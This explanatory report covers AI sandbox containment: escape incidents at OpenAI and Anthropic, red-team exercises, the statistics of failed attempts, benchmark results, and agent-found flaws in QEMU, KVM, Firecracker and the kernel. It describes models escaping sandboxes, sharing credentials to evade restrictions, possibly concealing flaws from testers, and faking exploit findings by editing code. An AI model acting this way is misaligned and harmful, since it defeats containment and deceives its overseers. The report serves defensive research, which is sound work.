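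Automated monitors searched the transcripts of recent internal evaluations and found no case of a model breaking the boundary of Anthropic's sandbox tooling to reach outside resources. They did find that models had used various misconfigurations, though without compromising any outside system. The models in those evaluations were mostly working on other tasks, so the result is weak evidence about what they could do if told to escape.

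### OpenAI's move to continuous testing

OpenAI announced similar testing in August 2026, though much of it was still planned. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company hardened and red-teamed its research environments during a two-week pause in some of its training. The company was only "investing in automation" for continuous testing against simulated attacks.

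Later that month, OpenAI gave more detail in its technical report on the July incident, in which its models had escaped through a package proxy. The plan had three parts:

- OpenAI was developing tools that use its own models to regularly test the security properties of its research environments.
- The tests would cover software components, supporting services and infrastructure configuration, instead of only individual systems.
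- Its existing security and red teams were carrying out initial assessments, while work to make the red teaming more autonomous and continuous was under way.

OpenAI listed all three under "Changes made", but only the initial assessments describe testing that had already begun.

After the August work, a model in training still managed to reach the live internet on September 20, through a DNS misconfiguration. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for 11 days.

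OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, describes a much larger exercise. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel*, teams of cooperating agents worked on isolated copies of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Their objectives were to reach the live internet, cross an internal security boundary, and communicate with agents in other sandboxes. Some tests gave an agent full control of its host to see whether the outer network controls would hold if the inner protections failed. In total, the agents used "hundreds of billions of tokens" (the units of text that a model processes).

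OpenAI also gave the agents source code, configuration details and documents describing possible vulnerabilities, so they achieved more than a model without this information would. It is safer for a defender to overestimate a model's abilities than to underestimate them, since a model may later obtain the same information.

OpenAI had already cut most of its training environment's outside connections but had kept some services for metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that during the exercise, the agents found flaws in almost all of these services that allowed limited internet access. They also escaped from virtual machines, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security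 overhaul* (2026) adds that they discovered a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool.

The agents found several ways to communicate between sandboxes, but these results are weaker evidence because in most of those tests OpenAI had pointed them to the channel or supplied a protocol.

OpenAI says it patched the flaws, tightened its network rules and informed the vendors. It resumed training on October 1, without internet access. On November 18, it wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it now red-teams its containment continuously with teams of its strongest models, and that it should not rely on sandboxing alone. By its own account, the third part of the August plan is in place.

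These tests now affect whether training can continue. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI already uses safety cases to decide whether training and evaluation go ahead, and that they include red-teaming with the most capable models. A failed escape attempt can therefore count as evidence of safety, so the strength of that evidence matters.

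### What a failed attempt proves

A successful escape proves that the sandbox has a flaw, but a failed attempt shows only that one model, with one prompt and one budget, did not get out of one configuration. Many failures can put an upper limit on how often such attempts succeed.

The formula for repeated code searches applies here too: if each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

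(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If a model fails to escape in 3,000 attempts, the upper bound on its escape rate is about 0.1% per attempt. If the true rate were higher, 3,000 straight failures would happen less than one time in twenty. But a rate of 0.1% would still allow about 100 escapes over 100,000 runs.

| Failed attempts, no escapes | 95% upper bound per attempt | Escapes still possible in 100,000 runs |
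|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | about 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 10 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | about 1 |

A developer needs about three times as many tests as real runs to bring the last column down to one escape. Few developers could run that many tests, so failed escape attempts alone will rarely justify relying on one sandbox for a large number of runs.

Anthropic's review found six affected runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. If affected runs occurred independently at that rate, a test of 3,000 runs would have an 88% chance of showing none. The six runs were not independent, since they came from three incidents, and the cause was an open connection rather than an escape. Still, an event this rare can easily be absent from a test of 3,000 runs and then occur during normal use.

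The 0.1% bound allows 100 escapes in 100,000 runs if the model tries as hard to escape in every run as it did in the tests, but in ordinary work it usually has no reason to. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic evaluation that gives Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside that would help them finish. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases. If a model made a determined attempt in a fifth of the 100,000 runs, the bound would allow about 20 escapes. The share is presumably lower in ordinary work, because the evaluation is designed to tempt the models.

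However, it can be much higher on some tasks, which an average over all tasks would hide. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, the cybersecurity evaluation its models were working on before the July incident. Those tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board, where they shared ways around their restrictions.

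Independence is as doubtful here as for repeated code searches, so the thousandth failure probably adds less information than the first. Suppose the 3,000 attempts come in batches of *m* = 100 that share a prompt and configuration, and that outcomes within a batch have a correlation of *r* = 0.1. A standard correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* = 10.9. The 3,000 attempts then give about as much information as 275 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%. A developer who has seen no escapes cannot measure this correlation and has to guess it.

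The assumption also fails when agents share information. In July, OpenAI's agents posted credentials and other discoveries on the message board, so one agent's progress helped the rest. A test in which every agent works alone would miss this risk. OpenAI's October exercise, which used cooperating teams, modeled it better.

The bound doesn't apply to a larger token budget. If the chance of escape per token stayed constant, ten times the budget would raise a 0.1% chance of escape per run to about 1%, or about 1,000 escapes in 100,000 runs. The real increase could be greater, because an agent can build on what it learned earlier in the run. OpenAI found that the longer its models worked, the more likely they were to probe their sandbox.

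The bound also stops holding when a stronger model is used, and no formula can correct for that. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its previous models would stop and return to the user when they hit a sandbox restriction, whereas a newer model often kept trying, including by looking for ways to act outside the sandbox. OpenAI could have learned very little about the newer model from thousands of failures by the older ones. A kernel update or a new supporting service also invalidates the bound, because the old tests covered a different sandbox. The need to retest after each of these changes is the best argument for continuous testing.

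### Can developers trust the tester?

One objection is that the tester is the model the sandbox has to contain. A model that developers do not trust to stay inside might find a way out and not report it. The run would then count as a failed escape attempt, and the statistical bound would be wrong no matter how many times they repeated the test.

When a model tests the sandbox that will contain it, the tester's having the same abilities as the contained model is less of a problem than dishonesty. If a model honestly tries to escape and fails, it is unlikely to succeed later with the same budget and information. This is a reason to include the model itself among the testers, as Anthropic recommends, even though its own report is not enough.

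A model can also give a wrong report without hiding anything. Anthropic questioned Opus 4.6 about the machine it had attacked in January. SC Media reports that the model described the machine as a target built for the exercise in 79% of its answers, and as a real machine that was still part of the exercise in the other 21%. It never concluded that the machine probably belonged to an unrelated third party. A model that reasons like this could leave its sandbox without realising it had anything to report. The logs of an outer sandbox would record that escape, but they would not show a way out that a model noticed and chose not to use.

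Developers can use several models, so that one may report a flaw that another misses or conceals. OpenAI's October exercise used several of its most capable models, including GPT-6 Astra Cyber and an internal research model. But models from one developer probably share much of their training and may have the same blind spots and habits. In November, OpenAI announced that researchers from the security company Cathedral would challenge its defences, but they too will use OpenAI's models. A competitor's model would be more independent, but the developer might have to show a rival its sandbox's source code. An open model that the developer can run itself avoids that problem but may be less capable.

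Developers can also plant flaws in the sandbox and count how many the tester reports. Suppose it reports 16 of 20 planted flaws (80%) and also finds 8 real ones. If real flaws are as hard to find as planted ones, there are about 10 real flaws (8 ÷ 0.8), and about two are still undiscovered. Planted flaws also test honesty, because if a capable model fails to report a flaw that weaker models found easily, developers have reason to suspect that it is hiding the flaw.

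A tester that reports all 20 planted flaws may still miss others. The formula for failed attempts gives a 95% upper bound of about 14% on the share of similar flaws that it misses. This bound may not hold for other kinds of flaw, since people can plant only the kinds they already know about, and an unknown flaw in a kernel may be much harder to find. A model might also recognise the planted flaws as a test, report those and stay silent about a real one. Siren's weakened sandboxes do not resolve these doubts, since they mainly measure whether a model will use an opening.

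Human review is the remaining check, and it has found problems that other testing missed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a test of ChatGPT Agent by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI's experts used the agent to help look for vulnerabilities and found two. They first thought that OpenAI's protections made both useless to an attacker. After further analysis, they combined the two with an attack on the agent's instructions, and the combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problems within one business day.

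METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, also found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in 2026. OpenAI told them it had patched all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

People can also catch false claims of success. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) describes an early run in which agents claimed 200 successful attacks on the Linux kernel. Human reviewers found that 20 of them had used a different flaw from the one the agent was supposed to test. But the project's initial search produced thousands of candidate flaws, too many for people to check by hand.

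Reviewers also make mistakes. Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so those environments stayed in use for too long. Nobody can read everything a large test produces. At roughly three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need about 2,500 working years to read 100 billion tokens. Much of that is probably repeated input, but people will still need other models to choose which transcripts they read, and will have to decide how far to trust those models.

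## How good are agents at finding flaws in sandboxes?

A failed escape attempt is useful evidence that a sandbox is secure only if the agent is good at finding flaws. Benchmarks can measure that ability because their builders know which weaknesses are present. Finding new flaws in real isolation software is better evidence that an agent can discover them, but people seldom publish searches that found nothing.

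### A benchmark for container escapes

In March 2026, researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released SandboxEscapeBench, which measures how often models can escape a container. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* describes its 18 tasks. In each one, the model has a command line inside a container and has to read a file outside it, on a virtual machine that serves as the outer sandbox.

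The researchers tell the model that it is in a container and that its goal is to escape, but not which weakness they put there. The model has network access but no search tool, and in most tasks it has root inside the container. An attempt succeeds only if the model submits the exact text of the file.

Four tasks concern orchestration software, eight concern the container runtime and its settings, and six concern the kernel. Eight of the 18 tasks rely on a misconfiguration, such as a container with far too many privileges or a writable folder shared from the host. The other ten rely on flaws from 2016 to 2024 that have CVE numbers and public exploits.

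Security experts rated each task from 1 to 5 by how long a professional experienced in container escapes would need. The researchers gave nine models five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded in 50% of its attempts and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%.

| Difficulty | Tasks | Weaknesses | Time for an expert | Successes of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
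| 1–2 | 6 | Misconfigurations | Up to 30 minutes | 30 of 30 |
| 3 | 7 | Two misconfigurations, five known flaws | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 14 of 35 |
| 4–5 | 5 | Known flaws | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 0 of 25 |

The researchers report a 40% success rate at level 3 and no successes at levels 4 and 5. Opus 4.5's overall score corresponds to 44 successes in 90 attempts, which implies 30 successes on the easiest tasks. The model therefore succeeded in at least 75% of its attempts on misconfigurations and at most 28% of its attempts on known flaws. By the formula for failed escape attempts, the 25 failures on the hardest tasks are still compatible with a success rate of up to 11%.

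Smaller models did much worse overall. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 18% of its attempts and the open model GPT-OSS-120B in 16%. They often matched the larger models on the most direct misconfigurations but fell behind when a task required adapting an exploit or carrying out several steps in order.

GPT-5.2 scored 27%, well below the older GPT-5. The researchers suspect that a change in training weakened its skills as an agent. It may also have been less willing to try. Wording typical of a refusal appeared partway through about 46% of its attempts, and it stopped before using up its budget in 92% of its failures, while Opus 4.5 never stopped early. A low score from a model that refuses is poor evidence that a sandbox would contain it, since a different prompt might change its behaviour.

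### Token budgets and hints

Success rates rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the token budget:

success rate ≈ *a* + *b* · log₁₀(tokens)

Under this relationship, each tenfold increase in tokens adds the same number of percentage points, *b*, to the average success rate across all the tasks. Success on a single flaw can instead jump from never to nearly always once the model has enough tokens to finish the exploit, so a developer cannot safely conclude from failures at 100,000 tokens that a flaw is out of reach. Many attempts cost only about a dollar, so an attacker could afford both larger budgets and many repeats.

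The researchers told GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 which weakness was present, to separate the ability to find a weakness from the ability to exploit it. With budgets below 100,000 tokens, the hints helped both models a lot, which suggests that finding the weakness takes up much of the early work. With larger budgets, the hints roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success rate on hard tasks but barely changed GPT-5's. The researchers guess that GPT-5 learned useful things about its surroundings when it searched unguided, and that the hint cut this search short.

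Hints are relevant to defenders because an agent given the source code, a threat model and a list of known flaws effectively starts with many of those hints. The benchmark's ordinary scores are for agents without that help.

### What the benchmark leaves out

Every task has a known solution, so the benchmark cannot measure whether a model finds new flaws. According to Help Net Security's *Breaking out*, all the successful escapes relied on misconfigurations or publicly known vulnerabilities, and the tests found no new ones. AISI also keeps a private set of tasks for its own evaluations.

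The models found four escape routes that the researchers had not intended. In two cases, a model logged in to the surrounding virtual machine with default credentials that the researchers had left in place. In the other two, a model used a known kernel flaw other than the one the task was about. The researchers closed these routes. The default credentials had not been planted as a test, but were an ordinary mistake by people who study sandbox escapes.

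The benchmark also has no monitoring, so a model can use conspicuous attacks without being detected. It does not cover escapes from virtual machines or attacks that exploit processor flaws. Its scores apply to Docker containers and Kubernetes, not to gVisor or microVMs.

### Newer models have outgrown it

These scores were out of date within about two months. The researchers tested newer models, including Mythos Preview, and raised the budget to 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview solved every task at least once in five attempts. Opus 4.5, released less than five months earlier, scored 56% in this comparison. That figure matches solving 10 of the 18 tasks at least once, which is probably why it differs from the 49% success rate per attempt.

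Counting a task as solved after a single success is a generous way to score a model, but it makes sense for defenders because an attacker may need to succeed only once. If each model made all 90 attempts, the number of failures gives a rough success rate per attempt.

| Model | Failures | Success rate per attempt | Failures in which the sandbox crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 84% | 14 |
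| GPT-5.4 Pro | 30 | 67% | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31 | 66% | 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 32 | 64% | 15 |

In all of Mythos Preview's failures, the sandbox stopped responding, usually because the model had run a destructive exploit, typically early in the attempt. The researchers count these crashes as failures because a crash attracts attention and leaves the agent unable to act. Operators can therefore treat an unexplained sandbox crash as a possible escape attempt.

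Some of the improvement comes from the larger budget, which was 40 times the original. Under the logarithmic relationship, that increase improves results about 1.6 times as much as a tenfold increase would. But the other three models had the same budget, so it does not explain why Mythos Preview did so much better than they did.

The March scores therefore show what models could do in early 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, but one model already solves every task in the benchmark, so the scores can no longer show how much better that model's successors are. The benchmark is still useful for testing cheaper models and for checking whether a particular container setup has any of the 18 weaknesses.

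### GPT-6 Astra's results on browsers

OpenAI's most detailed public evidence about a newer model concerns browsers. *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) explains why OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, its first model at that level. OpenAI defines a Critical model as one that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It therefore restricts access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

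Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that the training data might have included answers to the test, so it built an internal set of 20 high-severity flaws that had become public between June and August 2026. All were in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript and WebAssembly in Google's Chrome browser. To succeed, a model had to make V8 run code of the attacker's choice. Astra succeeded far more often than OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens.

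The task in this test was to write exploits for known flaws, but Astra also discovered two zero-days and used them in an exploit chain, an attack that combines several flaws. OpenAI was reporting the zero-days to the software's maintainers when it published the results. They complicate the score a little, because an exploit that relies on a zero-day does not show how well the model can use the flaw it was given.

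OpenAI then had experts lead assessments of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra built an exploit chain that began when the browser opened a web file, then escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to get from an ordinary user account to root. In its announcement, OpenAI does not name either product or explain how much the experts contributed, so the results are hard to compare with those of a model working alone. All the published scores also come from a version with fewer cyber restrictions than the one most customers use.

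Anthropic had reported similar abilities in April. Carlini and colleagues gave two models a set of flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine that Mozilla had since patched. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Mythos Preview also found new flaws in every major browser. In one case, it found the initial flaws and built a browser exploit by itself. Anthropic's researchers then helped it make the attack more severe by adding a sandbox escape and an attack on the operating system, so that a web page could write directly to the kernel.

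### How similar is a browser sandbox?

An attack on a browser, like an attack on a sandbox for AI code, starts with the attacker's program already running inside. So an agent that can analyze a browser, find a flaw in each layer and combine those flaws has skills that transfer to other sandboxes.

Browsers and containers have different layers, though. A web page normally needs two flaws to escape. The first is in an engine such as V8, because JavaScript by itself cannot open files or make system calls. The second lets the page's code out of the engine's process, which the operating system restricts. In a container, generated code can make system calls from the start, often as root, so an attacker does not need the step that Astra's V8 results measure. Those results are more relevant to sandboxes based on WebAssembly or JavaScript, where a flaw in the engine can be enough to escape.

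The full browser escape is a closer match because it ended with commands running on the host. But a browser's restricted process needs only the few system calls that a web page requires, while a sandbox for AI code has to run compilers, test suites and whatever else an agent installs. This broader interface gives an attacker more code to probe. *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* (Tan, Liu and Chen, 2026) describes the work needed to support it at Tencent, a Chinese technology company that runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day to train agents. Its engineers made more than 74,000 side-by-side comparisons with ordinary containers and fixed problems that appeared in real workloads.

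Flaws that agents have found in isolation software are better evidence than their success against browsers, which does not show how often they would escape from a microVM or gVisor.

### New flaws in runtimes, monitors and the kernel

WebAssembly runtimes are the best-documented case. In the Wasmtime search of spring 2026, the Bytecode Alliance traced six of the eleven flaws to the two compilers that translate WebAssembly into machine code. The effects ranged from host crashes and data leaks to access outside the sandbox's memory. The developers aimed the harness at the riskiest code, wrote the prompts and fixed the flaws, while the harness tested suspected bugs by reproducing them.

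Wasmtime's developers released fixes for all eleven flaws on the day they announced them. Neither of the two critical flaws affected the compiler and processor type that production systems most often use. Still, the release contained three times as many security advisories as Wasmtime had published in all of 2025. Wasmtime's maintainers ran the search, so there is little doubt that the flaws were real.

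Anthropic (2026) keeps a public list of flaws that Claude models have found in open-source software. The list includes a critical out-of-bounds write in WebAssembly Micro Runtime, another Bytecode Alliance project, and the out-of-bounds write in Firecracker that AWS patched in April. The CVE Program's *Out-of-bounds Write in Firecracker virtio-pci Transport* (2026) gives the Firecracker flaw a high severity score of 7.5, or 8.7 under the newer version of CVSS.

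The Firecracker flaw may be the one that Carlini and colleagues described in April, in an unnamed virtual machine monitor. Mythos Preview found the flaw they described without human help after the first prompt, but could not exploit it. According to the official record of the Firecracker flaw, running code on the host requires further conditions, such as a custom guest kernel.

For containers, the list includes the link-following flaw in runc, which could let a malicious container image write to the host's file system. It also includes two high-severity use-after-free errors in the Linux kernel, in which the kernel keeps using memory it has already released. Both could let an ordinary user become root. Whether code in a container could exploit them depends on which system calls the container's filter allows. Copy Fail, which Theori's AI system found, is the clearer threat to containers.

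Carlini and colleagues also report that Mythos Preview found many kernel flaws that allow out-of-bounds writes, including some that an attacker could trigger over a network. After several thousand scans, it had not turned any of the network flaws into a working attack, because the kernel has several layers of defence. It did better when it started from a local account, as code in a sandbox does, and produced nearly a dozen working exploits that combined two to four flaws to gain root access.

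Agents also find flaws in the software around a sandbox. The zero-days in OpenAI's package proxy are the best-known example. Anthropic's list includes out-of-bounds writes in nginx, a widely used web server and proxy, and in dnsmasq, a small DNS server. It also includes a command-injection flaw in gitoxide, a Rust implementation of Git. An attacker could exploit that flaw through a malicious repository to run code. A sandbox operator might use any of these programs without thinking of them as part of the sandbox's boundary.

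gVisor does not appear on Anthropic's list. That could mean that its design holds up well, but the list is a weak basis for saying so. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws by November 2, 2026, and its lists of public records name fewer than 200 of the 733 identifiers issued for them. A flaw in gVisor could be among those still under embargo, or the models may never have examined it closely.

### An escape from an ordinary virtual machine

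Many developers put coding agents in a full virtual machine on their own computer. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes what happened when a researcher at the security company told OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber to escape from one. The virtual machine used three pieces of open-source software: QEMU, a virtual machine monitor that can emulate many devices; KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that runs virtual machines; and libslirp, a library that connects them to a network.

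The researcher made the task harder in three stages. At first, the host's kernel had a recently announced flaw named Januscape, which had no public exploit. The agent wrote one in about an hour, and it crashed the host. The researcher then installed every update available for his Linux distribution, Debian 12. The agent escaped through libslirp, because Debian still shipped a version with a known flaw. It combined that flaw with a second bug, which libslirp's developers had fixed without labelling it as a security problem.

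Finally, the researcher built the newest QEMU and libslirp from source and left out every feature he did not need. After roughly 12 hours, the agent escaped again with a chain of four flaws. Three were zero-days, one each in QEMU, KVM and libslirp. The fourth was also in KVM. The kernel's developers had fixed it without recognising it as a security issue, so Debian had not picked up the fix. The agent also found three other flaws in QEMU and libslirp that had no patch at the time. It could not use one of them, a memory overflow in QEMU's display code, because the virtual machine ran without a display.

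The agent escaped twice. The article counts three escapes, but the first was a crash. The researcher's main job during the test was to restart the computer when it froze. The agent ran on the host and connected to the virtual machine from outside, so it could try again after a restart. An agent confined to the virtual machine would have had fewer chances, and its crashes might have alerted somebody. The researcher had also switched off the kernel's protections against processor flaws. The agent tried to exploit this but gave up because the method was too unreliable.

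Other researchers have had similar results with QEMU and comparable software. Calif's *MAD Bugs* reports that Claude found a way from a guest to the host through a virtual graphics device in QEMU, after a handful of human prompts. The prompts asked for both new flaws and ones already fixed in newer versions, so the case is stronger evidence that Claude can exploit flaws in QEMU than that it can discover unknown ones. Cyera's workflow found an integer overflow, an arithmetic error that can lead to memory corruption, in the graphics device of Oracle's virtual machine monitor, VirtualBox. Oracle confirmed the flaw but said someone else had already reported it. Agents also escaped from virtual machines in OpenAI's October exercise.

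Trail of Bits also ran the same model against Firecracker. The agent froze the host through kernel flaws that the kernel's developers had already fixed, but it did not escape. The researcher thinks it might have escaped with more time. His comparison supports the case for small monitors with few devices, though it rests on one tester and one computer.

Older advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends isolation by a hypervisor as a minimum, with a container inside it. QEMU with KVM meets that minimum, but GPT-5.6-Cyber got through it in about half a day.

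| Component | Class of flaw | Found with | Human share | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasmtime (11 flaws) | Compiler errors, out-of-bounds access, crashes, data leaks | Multi-agent harness | Targets, prompts and fixes | Fixed |
| WebAssembly Micro Runtime | Out-of-bounds write | Claude | Checking or reporting | Advisory published |
| Firecracker | Out-of-bounds write | Claude | Checking or reporting | Fixed |
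| runc | Link following | Claude | Checking and reporting | Advisory published |
| Linux kernel (2 flaws) | Use-after-free | Claude | Checking or reporting | CVEs published |
| Linux kernel (Copy Fail) | Privilege escalation | Theori's AI system | One prompt | Fixed |
| QEMU | Missing check on overlapping memory | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Task and restarts | Reported, unfixed in August |
| KVM | Outdated memory mapping | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Task and restarts | Fixed in the main kernel source |
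| libslirp | Copying data beyond a packet's end | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Task and restarts | Reported, unfixed in August |
| VirtualBox | Integer overflow | Custom workflow | Choice of target and design of workflow | Oracle already knew of it |

### Misconfigurations, known flaws and new flaws

The evidence is strongest for misconfigurations. In a controlled test with repeated attempts, a model from November 2025 solved all the easy cases, and models found default credentials that the researchers had overlooked. The models were told to escape, so the results show how well agents can do it, but not how often they would try. A developer should assume that a current agent will find an exposed control interface or a writable host folder if it looks for one.

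For known flaws, the evidence is nearly as good. The benchmark alone would leave some doubt, because its flaws are old and a model may remember the public exploits, but Januscape had no public exploit. Carlini and colleagues also gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 Linux kernel flaws from 2024 and 2025. It picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them, without human help. The two exploits that Anthropic describes in detail need a permission that most well-secured machines don't grant, so these numbers do not directly measure its ability to escape containers.

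Ordinary updates gave little protection, which is the most worrying part of this evidence. The researcher at Trail of Bits had installed every update Debian offered, but the agent still succeeded by using flaws whose fixes were already public. Because the source code is public, an agent can read a fix as soon as a project publishes it, while a fix not labelled as a security fix may take a long time to reach users. Trail of Bits now advises using a distribution that updates quickly.

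Agents' ability to find new flaws is harder to assess. They can clearly find some in isolation software, since AWS, the kernel's developers and the Wasmtime team have all issued fixes for flaws that agents found. How often a search succeeds is largely unknown, because most published cases are successes. Many of those cases come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell the models involved. The Wasmtime search and the Trail of Bits test come from outside those companies, although OpenAI gave Trail of Bits early access to its model.

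Finding a new flaw also falls well short of escaping a sandbox, and most entries in the table are single flaws. Only the QEMU test documents a complete escape from a virtual machine that relied mainly on new flaws, and the agent still needed one old flaw to complete it. None of these cases is an escape from an up-to-date Firecracker or gVisor sandbox.

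## How do security teams confirm that a bug found by an agent is real?

Developers confirmed and fixed the flaws that agents found in Wasmtime and Firecracker. But most findings reach a security team unconfirmed, and many turn out to be wrong, unimportant or already known. Teams therefore check them in stages, starting with scripts that take a second and ending with a human reviewer.

### How findings go wrong

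An agent can produce a false finding that looks well supported. Cloudflare reports that its agents would edit the source code until their exploit worked, then report the bug they had just created. Other agents wrote a test showing that a function meant to run commands did so, and rated this a critical vulnerability. Some exploits ran correctly but didn't demonstrate a real vulnerability, because they were based on a threat model that made no sense.

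A flaw can also be real but out of an attacker's reach. *Hunting Vulnerabilities Using Frontier Models* (Guillardoy and Nickels, 2026) describes a search of millions of lines of code at Okta, which sells login software, using Mythos Preview and a preview of OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. The models regularly overrated their findings, for example by rating them as if anyone on the internet could reach the code when Okta had not set it up that way.

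Okta ran four pipelines with both models on hundreds of repositories, because different sequences of steps tend to find different types of flaw. It accepted in advance that this would produce duplicates and probably more false findings. Any team that repeats its searches or changes models to find more flaws has to accept the same drawbacks.

By June 2026, Cloudflare's harness had produced 20,799 raw candidates, of which 12,057 survived validation. Not all the others were false, since some were duplicates and others still needed manual reproduction. Findings from another harness brought the total to 13,841. Cloudflare then removed 5,442 duplicates and set aside 1,154 findings that were low-risk or belonged to a different repository, which left 7,245 for its engineers to act on. Over time, the validator's rejection rate fell from 40% to 11%, which Cloudflare credits to better background information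 from its reconnaissance stage.

### The burden on open-source maintainers

A company that scans its own code has to check the results itself, but when researchers scan open-source software, much of that work falls to its maintainers. InfoQ (2026) cites Linux kernel maintainer Willy Tarreau, who said the kernel's security list had gone from two or three reports a week to between five and ten a day. He added that most of the reports are now correct. False alarms are only part of the problem, because a maintainer also has to read each correct report, judge its urgency and get the bug fixed.

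TechSpot (2026) reports that each Linux release now fixes nearly 2,000 flaws with CVE numbers, after several years at roughly 500, and attributes the rise to AI. Across software in general, Google counted 5,045 newly disclosed vulnerabilities in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws* (2026). Google's count does not separate flaws found by agents from the rest.

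Some researchers hold back findings until they have validated them. InfoQ reports that Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had several hundred crashes he had not had time to validate, and chose not to send unvalidated findings to the kernel's maintainers. This spares the maintainers false reports, but any real flaws among the crashes stay unfixed for longer.

OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, run with Trail of Bits, pays for some of the checking. Security engineers validate findings and then work with the projects on patches (The Hacker News, 2026). A backlog remains even so. On October 25, the programme's dashboard showed 1,995 findings in 68 projects, of which 1,316 were still waiting for a fix, according to Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026). In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman says that simply producing more findings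 for people to validate is an "anti-goal" for the company's own security work.

### Checks on paper

The simplest check is a script that uses no model. It confirms that the finding has all the required fields, the files and functions it cites exist, and the attached test and patch are well-formed. The script catches invented functions and wrong line numbers, and it gives the same result every time. It cannot establish whether the finding is true, because a false report may cite a real line in a harmless function.

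Next, a fresh agent tries to disprove the finding. It might notice that another function already checks the length of an input, or that an attacker would need permissions that make the attack pointless. Cloudflare uses a separate agent because one that judges its own work will confidently approve all of it. Cloudflare also doesn't let the second agent file findings of its own, so its only task is to look for mistakes.

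A validator that only reads code may accept a flaw that a firewall blocks in production, or reject a real one because of a plausible but mistaken counterargument. OpenAI provides a similar triage tool for its Codex Security product. An agent traces the path from the attacker's input to the dangerous operation, looks for evidence against the finding and records what it could not prove. OpenAI recommends using the tool to sort a backlog, and running the code when reading it leaves doubt.

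### Reproduction on running software

Dynamic validation means reproducing the flaw on running software. The agent builds the program, writes a proof of concept and runs it. Cloudflare requires the proof of concept to be a test that works on an unmodified copy of the code, so an agent cannot succeed by editing the program. Cloudflare treats a finding without a working test as fake.

Cloudflare says that in a typical case, a hunter compiles a thirty-line parsing loop with memory checks on. The run shows that the loop takes its step size from unrelated memory instead of from the message it is parsing. This is strong evidence that the loop is faulty. But the rest of the program may check every message before the loop receives it, so testing the whole program provides better evidence than testing a fragment.

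The largest published example is OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel in October 2026, described in *A thousand fewer paths to root*. Agents selected about 7% of the kernel's code to examine and reported 2,308 possible bugs within 12 hours. Other agents then tried to trigger each one in isolated virtual machines and reproduced 1,724 of them (74.7%) in 30 hours, according to Help Net Security. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that an expert takes about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report. At that speed, one person would need nearly six working years to check all 2,308 findings.

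A failed reproduction does not prove that a finding is false. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* reports that incorrect analysis by the model apparently accounted for 3% of the remaining findings. If that means 3% of the 584 unreproduced findings, about 18 were wrong for this reason, and many of the others may be real bugs that the agents could not trigger.

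An agent can appear to reproduce its assigned bug when it has actually exploited a different one. After some of its agents reached root this way, OpenAI tightened the task rules and added an independent check that each exploit uses the intended bug.

### The CyberGym method

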